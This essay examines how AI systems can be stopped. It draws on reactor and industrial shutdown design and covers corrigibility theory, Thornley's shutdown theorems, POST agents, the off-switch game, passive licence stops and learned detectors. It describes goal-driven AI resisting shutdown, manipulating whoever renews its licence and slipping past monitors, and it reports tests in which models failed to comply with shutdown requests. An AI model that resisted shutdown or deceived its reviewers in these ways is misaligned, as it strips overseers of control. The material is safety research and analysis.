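In software, a tiny change can have an effect of any size. Suppose a program measures time by counting milliseconds in a 32-bit number, which can hold 4,294,967,296 different values. After 49.7 days the count returns to zero. A 49-day test would find nothing wrong. On the fiftieth day the program might calculate that an event had happened far in the past or the future, which could cause a harmless error in a log or could open a valve. An engineer couldn't predict which from the size of the mistake or from the 49 days of correct operation.

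Physical systems can change abruptly too, as SNAP-10A's bare core would have in water. But that would have required a large change in the core's surroundings, and the engineers could list the likely changes in advance. A program with only 100 independent on-off settings has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

Engineers can test a random sample instead. If 1,000 tests produce no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Both figures assume that the tests are a fair sample of the conditions in which people will use the system. Such a sample is difficult to get for an AI model, because the model keeps receiving text that nobody has written before. *How Could AI Eliminate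 Humanity?* notes that testing may miss behaviour that appears only in different conditions of use.

Retraining a model can also make earlier tests obsolete without changing the hardware it needs. According to vLLM, DeepSeek built the official release of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same structure as the preview. The official release scored 62.7 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, compared with 12.8 for the preview. An inspector who knew only the file size and number of chips could not have predicted the difference. Measurements of a reactor's core and its surroundings, by contrast, are enough to calculate whether the reactor can run.

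### When a partial stop helps

Stopping most copies can be worthwhile even if some escape. Suppose each of 1,000 copies sends fraudulent messages at the same rate, and a lapse in their licences stops all but the 40 on older chips. The number of messages falls by 96%. If the number of copies then doubles every month, it will take more than four and a half months to return to 1,000, but if it doubles every day, it will take less than five days.

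How fast the number of running AI copies can double depends more on hardware than on copying time. An 893-gigabyte file of model weights takes about 12 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits a second, but running a thousand copies would require 8,000 accelerators. Controlling access to accelerators can therefore limit the spread of a model whose weights have already escaped, though it can't eliminate the model.

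A partial stop is also more effective if the copies it reaches are hard to replace. *Signals in the Noise* describes agents that carry out actions on a local computer but rely on a frontier model, run by one of a few large providers, for reasoning. Cutting off the provider would leave the local program without its most capable part. Several people interviewed for the study doubted that models on consumer hardware could soon replace the frontier model, because those models' reasoning was still very limited. But an open-weight model on a rented machine with eight accelerators would be a much better substitute, so cutting off the provider would be less effective.

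The time gained is valuable only if people can use it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, they need the ability to detect and locate the dangerous activity, the authority to interrupt it, and another way to keep essential services going. Otherwise the remaining copies may recover before anyone finds them, or officials may have to restart the system because a hospital or bank depends on it.

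A partial stop also helps more with some harms than with others. Large-scale fraud depends on many copies working for a long time, so stopping most of them prevents most of the damage. But one remaining copy may be enough to publish a stolen file.

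## What changes when the system can anticipate being stopped?

An AI system that pursues a goal may have a reason to avoid shutdown, because it usually can't achieve the goal after it stops. Nothing in a reactor works this way; the neutrons in SNAP-10A would have behaved the same with or without springs under the reflector. Passive shutdown is appealing for AI because it could work whatever the system's goals were. But someone still has to decide whether the system may continue, and the system may be able to influence that person or the evidence they see.

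Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, contrasts MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, with an imagined robot. MuZero has no information about the people who could switch it off and no way to stop them, so whether it shuts down depends only on them. The robot has a goal, can predict that people might switch it off, and can interfere with the switch, so whether it shuts down also depends on its goal. Words such as "goal" and "prefer" describe behaviour here. A system prefers one outcome to another if it reliably chooses the first, whether or not it has feelings about either.

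### Why a goal gives a reason to keep running

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers agents that choose whichever action has the highest expected score on some fixed measure. Suppose a system scores one point for each document it translates and could translate 100 more between noon and evening. If it is shut down at noon, it won't earn those points. Avoiding the shutdown scores higher, so the system would choose to avoid it even if nobody had programmed in a survival instinct.

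The same reasoning applies to corrections. Suppose the programmers find they rewarded speed when they meant to reward accuracy. Changing the measure would lower the system's future score on the old measure, which still guides its choices.

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with correction despite these incentives. A corrigible system would:

- tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or switch it off;
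- not deceive or manipulate its programmers;
- repair safety measures that break, or at least report the fault;
- preserve people's ability to correct it, including in any new systems it creates.

They then try a simple remedy, which is to give the system its normal score as long as nobody presses a shutdown button, and a fixed score for shutting down if somebody does. The fixed score is difficult to choose.

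Suppose that normal work is worth 100 points and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. By giving up 10 points of normal work, the system could lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. If shutting down scores s, leaving the button alone is worth 50 + 0.5s. Making a press less likely is worth 81 + 0.1s, which is better if s is below 77.5. Making a press more likely is worth 9 + 0.9s, which is better if s is above 102.5. The safe range shrinks as interference gets cheaper:

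| Cost of interfering | Shutdown scores that give no reason to interfere |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 77.5 to 102.5 |
| 1 point | 97.75 to 100.25 |
| Nothing | Exactly 100 |

A score for being shut down that is too high could be as dangerous as one that is too low, because the system might misbehave to provoke a shutdown.

Giving shutdown the same score as normal work makes the system indifferent to its shutdown button. But an indifferent system has no reason to repair the button if it breaks, and the shutdown score has to change whenever the value of normal work does. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

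### Thornley's theorems and a proposed solution

Thornley asked how general the problem is and proved three theorems about agents whose choices are consistent in certain ways. For example, adding a third option must not reverse an agent's preference between the other two. Roughly, the theorems say that:

- an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it;
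- an agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences;
- a patient agent will accept a cost now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

Suppose an agent would gain 10 points in ten days by influencing the shutdown button. If it values a point 10% less for each day of delay, the gain is worth about 3.5 points today, so it would give up as many as 3.5 points now to influence the button. If it discounts by only 1% a day, it would give up as many as 9. Discounting less helps a system carry out long projects, so making it more useful may also make it harder to stop.

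A later paper tries to avoid the problem by dropping the earlier results' assumption that an agent with no preference between two options gains one as soon as either option improves slightly. People don't always choose this way. Someone might pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint.

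*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to treat the length of their own run in a similar way. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is one possible run of the agent. A POST agent has preferences between runs of the same length, but none between runs of different lengths, however good or bad either is. Under some further conditions, such an agent maximizes its expected score while ignoring the probability of each run length.

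Suppose an agent can interfere with its shutdown at a cost of one point:

| Choice | Score in a short run | Score in a long run | Chance of a long run | Expected score | Sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 4 | 10 | 50% | 7.0 | 14 |
| Interfere | 3 | 9 | 90% | 8.4 | 12 |

An ordinary agent compares expected scores and interferes with shutdown, whereas a POST agent compares the sums of its scores across short and long runs. The POST agent leaves shutdown alone because it won't give up even a little of its score to change how long it runs. But it might still deceive people for other reasons. If hiding a mistake raised its score in both short and long runs, it would do so, which could delay shutdown as a side effect.

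*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to train this behaviour. The agents collected coins on a small grid and could press a button to get more time. An agent earned less if it kept choosing runs of the same length, and it couldn't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy was to choose a length at random. With two lengths available, an agent that collected every coin it could would earn about 0.95 points on its second run if it repeated the first length and 1.05 if it switched.

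A neutrality score of 1 means an agent splits its choices evenly between two lengths of time. On grids they had not seen in training, agents trained by two standard methods scored 0.75 and 0.77. They collected about three quarters of the coin value available in the time they had chosen, 11% and 18% more than agents trained in the ordinary way. A language model given written versions of the game scored 0.96 for neutrality and collected everything available. The games are very simple, and Cullen and colleagues describe the results as early evidence.

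In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. If a short run yields 2 points and a long one 4, an agent that always chooses the long run earns 4, while one that chooses each equally often averages 3. If the long run yields 100, the first agent earns 100 and the second averages 51. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning, because it counts only what an agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose. Thornley argues that POST agents could still pursue goals effectively in realistic settings, where they would rarely be certain how long they would run.

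### How much do the theorems prove?

Thorstad also doubts that much about catastrophic risk follows from the theorems. A system may have several goals, and some could favour stopping when asked, such as respecting people's wishes. Thorstad's dog would rather eat the unpleasant things it finds on walks, but drops them when told to. Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request adds a reason to comply and is also evidence that continuing may be harmful.

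*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which suggest that most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown. Training doesn't pick goals at random, so a tendency among most possible goals is weak evidence of how a particular system will behave.

Published tests have found some models interfering with shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) reported that seven models failed to comply with 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of shutdown requests in three settings, and that no model complied every time. A few months earlier, Thorstad considered the test evidence too limited to predict how future systems would behave when a catastrophe was at stake. This is a reasonable criticism of confident forecasts, but anyone designing a shutdown mechanism has to plan for resistance even if it is only possible.

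### The off-switch game

Indifference and neutrality both try to remove a system's reason to interfere with its switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, look for a reason to keep the switch working. Their game has a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It tries to do what is best for the human, but is uncertain what U is. The robot moves first and has three choices:

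1. It can act at once, without giving the human a chance to stop it. The result is worth U.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can defer, by proposing the action and waiting. The human then either allows the action, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot estimates that the action has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If the human knows the true value and always decides correctly, deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 on average. The robot gains an average of 2 points by leaving the switch alone, because the human will use it only when the action is bad.

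Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. The human then allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth:

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e

This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 0.18.

| Chance that the human errs | Value of deferring | Better choice for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.00 | Defer |
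| 5% | 8.45 | Defer |
| 10% | 7.90 | Defer |
| 25% | 6.25 | Act at once |
| 50% | 3.50 | Act at once |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer its passenger an off-switch, because the toddler can't judge whether the car is driving well.

The robot's confidence also affects whether it defers. If it put the chance of a bad outcome at 1% instead of 10%, acting at once would seem to be worth 9.7, and it would defer only to a human who erred less than about 2% of the time. Suppose the true chance was still 10% and the human erred 5% of the time. The overconfident robot would act at once and average 7, while deferring would have averaged 8.45. But a robot that is too uncertain is less useful, and the loss is greater when it has many actions to choose from.

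Real people also tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the human wrongly blocked a good action 12% of the time but wrongly allowed a bad one only 2% of the time, deferring would be worth about 7.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose estimate of U follows a bell curve:

incentive to defer = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here μ is the robot's average estimate, and the variance σ² measures its uncertainty. π(U) is the chance that the human allows an action worth U. E[π′(U)] is the average slope of π, so it is large when the human's decisions respond strongly to the action's true value. P(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has a reason to defer when the result is positive.

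The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human's overruling were as unrelated to the action's value as a lightning strike. A passive shutdown caused by a timer running out, or by a licence lapsing because of a network fault, carries no information about whether the system was doing harm. A robot in the off-switch game would have no reason to keep such a trigger working, though a refusal by someone who had examined the evidence would give it one. Passive triggers therefore have to work without the cooperation that the game explains.

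Later research has extended the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers players with different information, and finds that giving either player more information can make the robot defer either more or less. A careful human can still make mistakes if the robot has seen something that the human hasn't.

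The game also assumes that the robot is trying to do what is best for the human. Soares and colleagues had already warned that uncertainty about a goal would not help if the programmers described the goal badly. They imagine a system that tries to maximize people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It might study which drugs work best, then resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U in their game, and that a robot with other sources might have less reason to defer.

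### A stop that needs no theory of motives

All these proposals depend on what a system is trying to do, or on training it to choose in a particular way, but a passive stop does not. When a chip's licence lapses, the program stops whether it was resisting shutdown or translating documents, so the chip's designers needn't decide whether Thornley or Thorstad is right about how likely resistance is. As with the Simplex architecture, a simple mechanism can limit a complex system that nobody fully understands.

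A passive stop is in effect an attempt to put a capable system in MuZero's position, where its goals make no difference to whether it stops. Soares and colleagues object that it is unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a system more intelligent than its designers might find a weakness they had missed. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, when a better designer would change the heating.

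Their argument is a good reason not to rely on a barrier alone, and not to treat one as permission to build a system that would otherwise be too dangerous. It is a weaker argument against having a barrier as a backup. Thornley presents POST as a third line of defence, in case training fails both to make a system do what people want and to make it averse to resisting shutdown. A passive stop could be another line of defence if it didn't depend on the same training.

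### Influence over the renewal decision

Even a system that can't alter the licence check may still influence whether its licence is renewed. The person who decides may rely on reports the system has written, tests it has taken, or a summary of its work by another copy of the same model.

Thornley points out that resisting shutdown is hard to define without considering what people want. A system can avoid an early shutdown by manipulating its user or by satisfying them, and only the manipulation counts as resistance. A licensed chip cannot detect the difference because it checks only the signature on its license, which is valid even if the issuer was misled.

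A system that shuts down by default needs people to keep approving its operation, not just to refrain from ordering it to stop. Repeated approval is harder to get, but needing it gives a system with long-term goals a recurring reason to influence whoever grants it.

More frequent reviews don't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a dangerous system has an 80% chance of passing each review. If the reviews are independent, its chance of passing ten in a row is about 11%. But if all ten rely on the same misleading test result, a system that passes the first will pass the rest, so its chance of passing all ten is still 80%. Repetition helps little when the reviews share a flaw, as with identical channels in a reactor protection system.

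The issuer could renew a system's licence by mistake even if the system had no goal of staying on. If its training rewarded reports that people approved of, the system might learn to write reports that were more persuasive than accurate, and these could mislead the issuer.

### Why a temperature is easier to trust

An automatic trigger could take the decision away from the issuer. In the Curie point latch, a magnetic alloy releases a control rod when the coolant leaving the core gets too hot. An AI system could instead have a learned detector, a program that is trained on examples to recognize bad behaviour and triggers a shutdown when it does.

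The alloy responds to temperature, which is closely connected to the danger because excessive heat damages a core. Engineers can heat a sample in a furnace, measure the temperature at which it loses its magnetism, and repeat the test as often as they like. Nothing in the core adapts to the alloy over time, for example by becoming dangerous at a lower temperature.

A learned detector responds to patterns in what a system writes or does, and these patterns may be only loosely connected to harm. To measure the detector's accuracy, researchers need examples they already know to be harmful or harmless. Such examples are hard to collect for deception, because the most successful cases go unnoticed. The system may also behave in ways unlike anything in the detector's training examples.

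The system can also change in response to the detector. Suppose it could misbehave in 1,000 ways and the detector recognizes 990 of them. The detector would score 99% on a test that covered all 1,000. If developers then trained the system to avoid everything the detector caught, only the other ten kinds of misbehaviour might remain, and the detector would catch none of them. This could happen even if the system had no intention of avoiding detection, because the training would remove only the misbehaviour that the detector caught.

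Soares and colleagues make a similar argument about penalties for deception. If a system still benefits from misleading its programmers, a penalty gives it a reason to look for ways to mislead them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Even if the search fails, they argue, the programmers have built a system that is working against them. A shutdown that follows detection would act like a penalty for any system whose goals it interrupted.

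Temperature triggers also miss some dangers. SNAP-10A's rod responded to a cold pipe but not a hot one. A physical trigger on a chip, like the self-tripping breaker, may be reliable but unable to detect the relevant danger. A learned detector can check for that danger directly and may be a useful addition to a time limit or a human review. But a high score on past examples is much weaker evidence of how the detector will perform in the future than a furnace test is of how the alloy will perform.

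### Chernobyl as a comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the researchers who introduced corrigibility, draw a more pessimistic lesson from reactors. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares controlling superintelligent AI to controlling a nuclear reactor, and uses the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl as its main example. A nuclear reaction feeds on itself, can grow faster than operators can respond, and has a narrow margin between steady power and runaway growth. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI would have similar properties, but that its builders would understand it far less well than nuclear engineers understood reactors.

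Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI system to pursue goals that its developers did not choose. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they think the preferences produced by training could be as hard to foresee as the peacock's tail was in evolution. A reactor can also behave in ways its operators don't expect, but it has no goal that a shutdown would frustrate.

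The margin in a reactor is narrow, at one dollar of reactivity. At Chernobyl, the shutdown system made matters worse. As the control rods entered the core, their graphite sections displaced water that had been absorbing neutrons, which briefly added reactivity in the lower part of the core.

Just over three weeks before the Chernobyl accident, EBR-II, which was governed by the same laws of physics, shut itself down when it overheated. Reactors therefore offer an example of success as well as a warning. But EBR-II's engineers could rely on the core to respond the same way each time, which might not be true of an AI system that could recognize a test.

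Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, replies that the book's thesis remains unproven. One of the three questions is how hard it will be to align AI systems, meaning to make them pursue the goals people intend. Chernobyl can show how much harm a mistake can do, but it can't show how hard alignment will be, because a reactor has no goals to align. If alignment proves manageable, an AI system might help its operators stop it by reporting a broken switch or warning them that something has gone wrong.

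## What does a mistaken shutdown cost?

A mistaken shutdown interrupts useful work, and in some systems it creates a new danger. If false stops are frequent, people also start to bypass the safeguard, which then can't act when the danger is real. Designers can reduce these harms by requiring sensors to agree before a stop, letting the machine halt in an orderly way, or making the stop reversible, though each measure has drawbacks.

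### Two ways to be wrong

A shutdown system can fail to act when there is danger, or act when there is none. Engineers who design automatic shutdowns for refineries and chemical plants call the first a dangerous failure and the second a safe failure. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018) gives the example of a shutoff valve. If the valve jams open, nobody notices until it has to close. If its air supply breaks, the valve closes at once and stops the plant even though there is no danger.

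The name "safe failure" is slightly misleading, because people have to investigate a false stop and restart the plant. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) points out that this gives them more chances to make mistakes. IEC 61511, an international standard for industrial safety systems, requires designers to specify the highest rate of false stops they will accept.

Adding sensors can reduce either kind of error, missed dangers or false alarms, depending on how many sensors must agree to trigger a shutdown. Suppose each sensor misses a real danger with probability 0.01, raises a false alarm with probability 0.01 when there is no danger, and errs independently of the others.

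- If any one of two sensors can stop the machine, the system misses a danger only when both do, with probability 0.01² = 0.0001. But either can cause a false stop, so that probability rises to 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199.
- If both sensors must agree, the two figures change places.
- If two of three must agree, the system errs only when at least two sensors are wrong. The probability is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298 for either kind of error.

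Real sensors also have common-cause failures. Engineers often assume these make up a fixed proportion of all failures, called the beta factor. If that proportion is 10%, all three sensors fail together with probability 0.001, and each fails separately with probability 0.009. The two-of-three system then errs with probability 0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³), or about 0.00124.

The table gives missed dangers per 10,000 real dangers, and false stops per 10,000 checks when there is no danger.

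| Sensors needed to stop | Missed, independent | False stops, independent | Missed, 10% shared | False stops, 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Any one of two | 1 | 199 | 11 | 189 |
| Both of two | 199 | 1 | 189 | 11 |
| Two of three | 3 | 3 | 12 | 12 |

With shared faults, the one-of-two system misses about 11 times as many dangers as it does without them. It also makes slightly fewer false stops, because some false alarms coincide. exida's *Frequently Asked Question* describes the same pattern. In the two-of-three system, shared faults cause about four-fifths of the errors. Three AI monitors trained on the same examples could share far more than 10% of their mistakes.

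The best arrangement depends on how common danger is. Suppose it is present in one of 10,000 checks and the sensors are independent. Stopping when either of two sensors detects danger would produce about 199 false stops, while stopping only when two of three detect it would produce about three. Both would produce about one justified stop. The two-sensor arrangement misses slightly fewer dangers, but this is worth the extra false stops only if a missed danger does about 990,000 times as much harm as a false stop. A catastrophe might be that much worse than a minute's pause, but most accidents are not.

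### Stopping safely

A reactor can stop its chain reaction at once, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it lands. Many industrial machines fall between the two, and IEC 60204-1, the standard for their electrical equipment, defines three categories of stop:

| Category | What happens | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine loses power immediately | Off |
| 1 | The machine halts under control, then loses power | Off |
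| 2 | The machine halts under control | On |

When a robot arm makes a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path until it is still. According to a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL, an emergency stop must override every other function, and a risk assessment determines whether it must be category 0 or 1.

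Some uses of AI can tolerate the equivalent of a category 0 stop. A training run loses only the work done since it last saved its progress, which averages half an hour if it saves every hour. An agent that changes a company's records is more like the robot arm. If it loses power after deleting an old record and before writing the new one, the company has neither. Databases avoid this by grouping changes into transactions, which either finish completely or have no effect.

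| Use of AI | Effect of an abrupt stop | What would limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Translating documents | The work is late | Another tool, or patience |
| Training a model | Recent progress disappears | Regular saves |
| Updating records or making payments | A task may be half done | Transactions, or a short controlled stop |
| Helping hospital staff prioritize patients | Decisions slow down | Staff who can do the work themselves |
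| Steering a vehicle | The vehicle may crash | A simple backup controller |

A controlled stop is riskier with a system that doesn't cooperate, because the system keeps running while it halts. The industrial robot controller described in *Protective stop and emergency stop* limits this risk by using motors to halt the robot and cutting the power after about a second. An AI system could likewise lose power after a fixed time, whether or not it had finished halting. The time would have to be short, since software can do much more in a second than a robot arm can.

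### When two models disappeared

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5, which had been available for three days. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it abruptly cut off all users.

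*13th June 2026* (Willison, 2026) describes how a user timed the shutdown with a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The greetings stopped working at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. An error message recommended an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was still available.

Whether this was a false stop is disputed. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, so that the model could find and potentially exploit software flaws. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had added new safeguards. This is consistent with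 either account. Fable 5 returned for general use on 1 July, and Mythos 5 for a group of approved American organizations.

Some of the harm fell on people who were trying to make computers safer. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the decision because it took a tool away from defenders. The damage to most companies was probably small. Forrester's *Total Recall* says that few had built the models into their products in so short a time, but warns that the next suspension may come later in a model's life.

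Replacing a model can take work and introduce errors. The morning after the withdrawal, a developer named Kondratiuk tried another company's model on a daily task, turning specifications into lists of engineering jobs, and reported two failures in *Fable 5 Went Dark Friday Night*. The new model gave vague answers until Kondratiuk spent about 20 minutes rewriting the instructions. More seriously, a step that should have fetched live data did nothing and produced no error, so the output looked plausible but used old data. This was one person's trial run on one task, but a silent failure like this would be easy to miss during a real outage.

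Most of what was published in 2026 about preparing for such outages was advice, so it is hard to tell from it how many organizations had prepared. Kondratiuk cites an IBM finding that 88% of enterprises lack a complete inventory of the AI they run, and a company without one may not know what has stopped. Forrester recommends keeping such an inventory and testing replacement models in advance. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) advises companies to rank their uses of AI by importance, autonomy, reversibility and dependence on a particular model. It recommends pausing work that can't tolerate a weaker or different model, and notes that some work may have to "fail back" to people, which is possible only if they still know how to do it.

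By October, several kill-switch bills were before Congress, and McEachran (2026) warned in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown could disrupt work around the world and that organizations needed a plan. The June withdrawal was a mild test of such plans because it left Anthropic's other models running. If a fault at a licence issuer stopped a data centre's chips, every model there would stop, including any backups. A backup would help only if it ran on hardware that didn't depend on the same issuer.

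### Why people switch safeguards off

A false stop has an obvious and immediate cost, while the accident that a safeguard might prevent may never happen. After many false stops, operators may therefore lose trust in the safeguard. Ye warns that they may bypass it, temporarily or permanently.

A well-known example is the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico where an explosion killed 11 people in April 2010. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, later told federal investigators that the general alarm had been "inhibited". Sensors still reported fire and gas to a computer, but somebody had to sound the alarm by hand. Williams said the managers did not want false alarms to wake people at night. Transocean, which owned the rig, said the setting was intentional and followed accepted maritime practice.

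Even a short bypass can cancel the benefit of a very sensitive safeguard. In the example with independent sensors, a system that stops when either of two sensors trips misses 0.01% of dangers, while one that requires two of three misses about 0.03%. If operators grew tired of the first system's false stops and bypassed it for two hours a year, it would lose its whole advantage, assuming that danger was equally likely at any time. If they bypassed it for a week a year, it would miss about 1.9% of dangers, roughly 65 times as many as the two-of-three system.

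Chips that need licences would probably create similar pressure. After a network fault stopped its machines, a company might ask for longer licences, which would also delay a justified stop. It might ask for an override for its own staff. A hospital would have good reason to want one, but whoever held it could also keep the chips running after a justified refusal to renew the licence. Or governments might exempt essential services, which would make a dangerous system running in one of them harder to stop. Nobody uses such chips yet, so this is a prediction from experience with other machines.

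Some pressure is reasonable, because a safeguard that stops a hospital's computers every week is badly designed. The remedy is to find and fix the cause of the false stops. The fix may include a longer licence if the issuer can accept the delay. Plants also need to bypass safeguards during maintenance, and many limit the risk by requiring written permission and setting a deadline for ending the bypass.

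### Stops that can be undone

People can act on weaker evidence if they can reverse a stop. Suppose an AI system might cause $1 billion of damage and a stop would prevent all of it. Stopping is worthwhile on average if

chance of danger × damage prevented > cost of stopping

If a temporary pause costs $1 million, it is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 0.1%. If deleting the system means rebuilding it for $200 million, deletion is worthwhile only when the chance is above 20%. An official who thought the chance was 5% should order the pause but not the deletion. If deletion were the only option, the official would have to leave the system running while waiting for stronger evidence.

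The House bill on AI kill switches reflects this reasoning by requiring companies to preserve a system's weights. But a reversible stop still has drawbacks, and restarting the system doesn't always restore what people had before. When Fable 5 came back, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and was more restricted in coding.

Operators can also test a reversible stop on the machine it protects. In Ye's formulas, a single device that develops hidden faults at a rate λ and is tested at intervals of T is broken for an average fraction λT/2 of the time. If such faults appear once in ten years, yearly tests leave the device broken 5% of the time (0.1 × 1/2), and monthly tests about 0.4%. Testing a one-way stop this way would destroy the machine, so engineers have to test copies or individual parts instead. Operators may be less willing to rely on a mechanism they have never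 seen work.

People may undo a reversible stop too soon. The staff at Salem did this when they restarted the reactor without noticing that its breakers had failed. ISO 13850, the design standard for industrial emergency stops, gives some protection against a hasty restart. Releasing the emergency button must not restart the machine, so someone has to decide separately to start it.

An irreversible shutdown makes sense when nobody will be able to keep the system off, or when restarting it would be worse than losing it. Nobody could have supervised the SNAP-10A reactor for the thousands of years it would spend in orbit, but because its shutdown was irreversible, one electrical fault ended the mission while the reactor was still healthy. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent would be deleting the weights, which would be permanent only if no other copy survived. An operator could therefore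 lose a valuable system and still not be certain that nobody could restart it.
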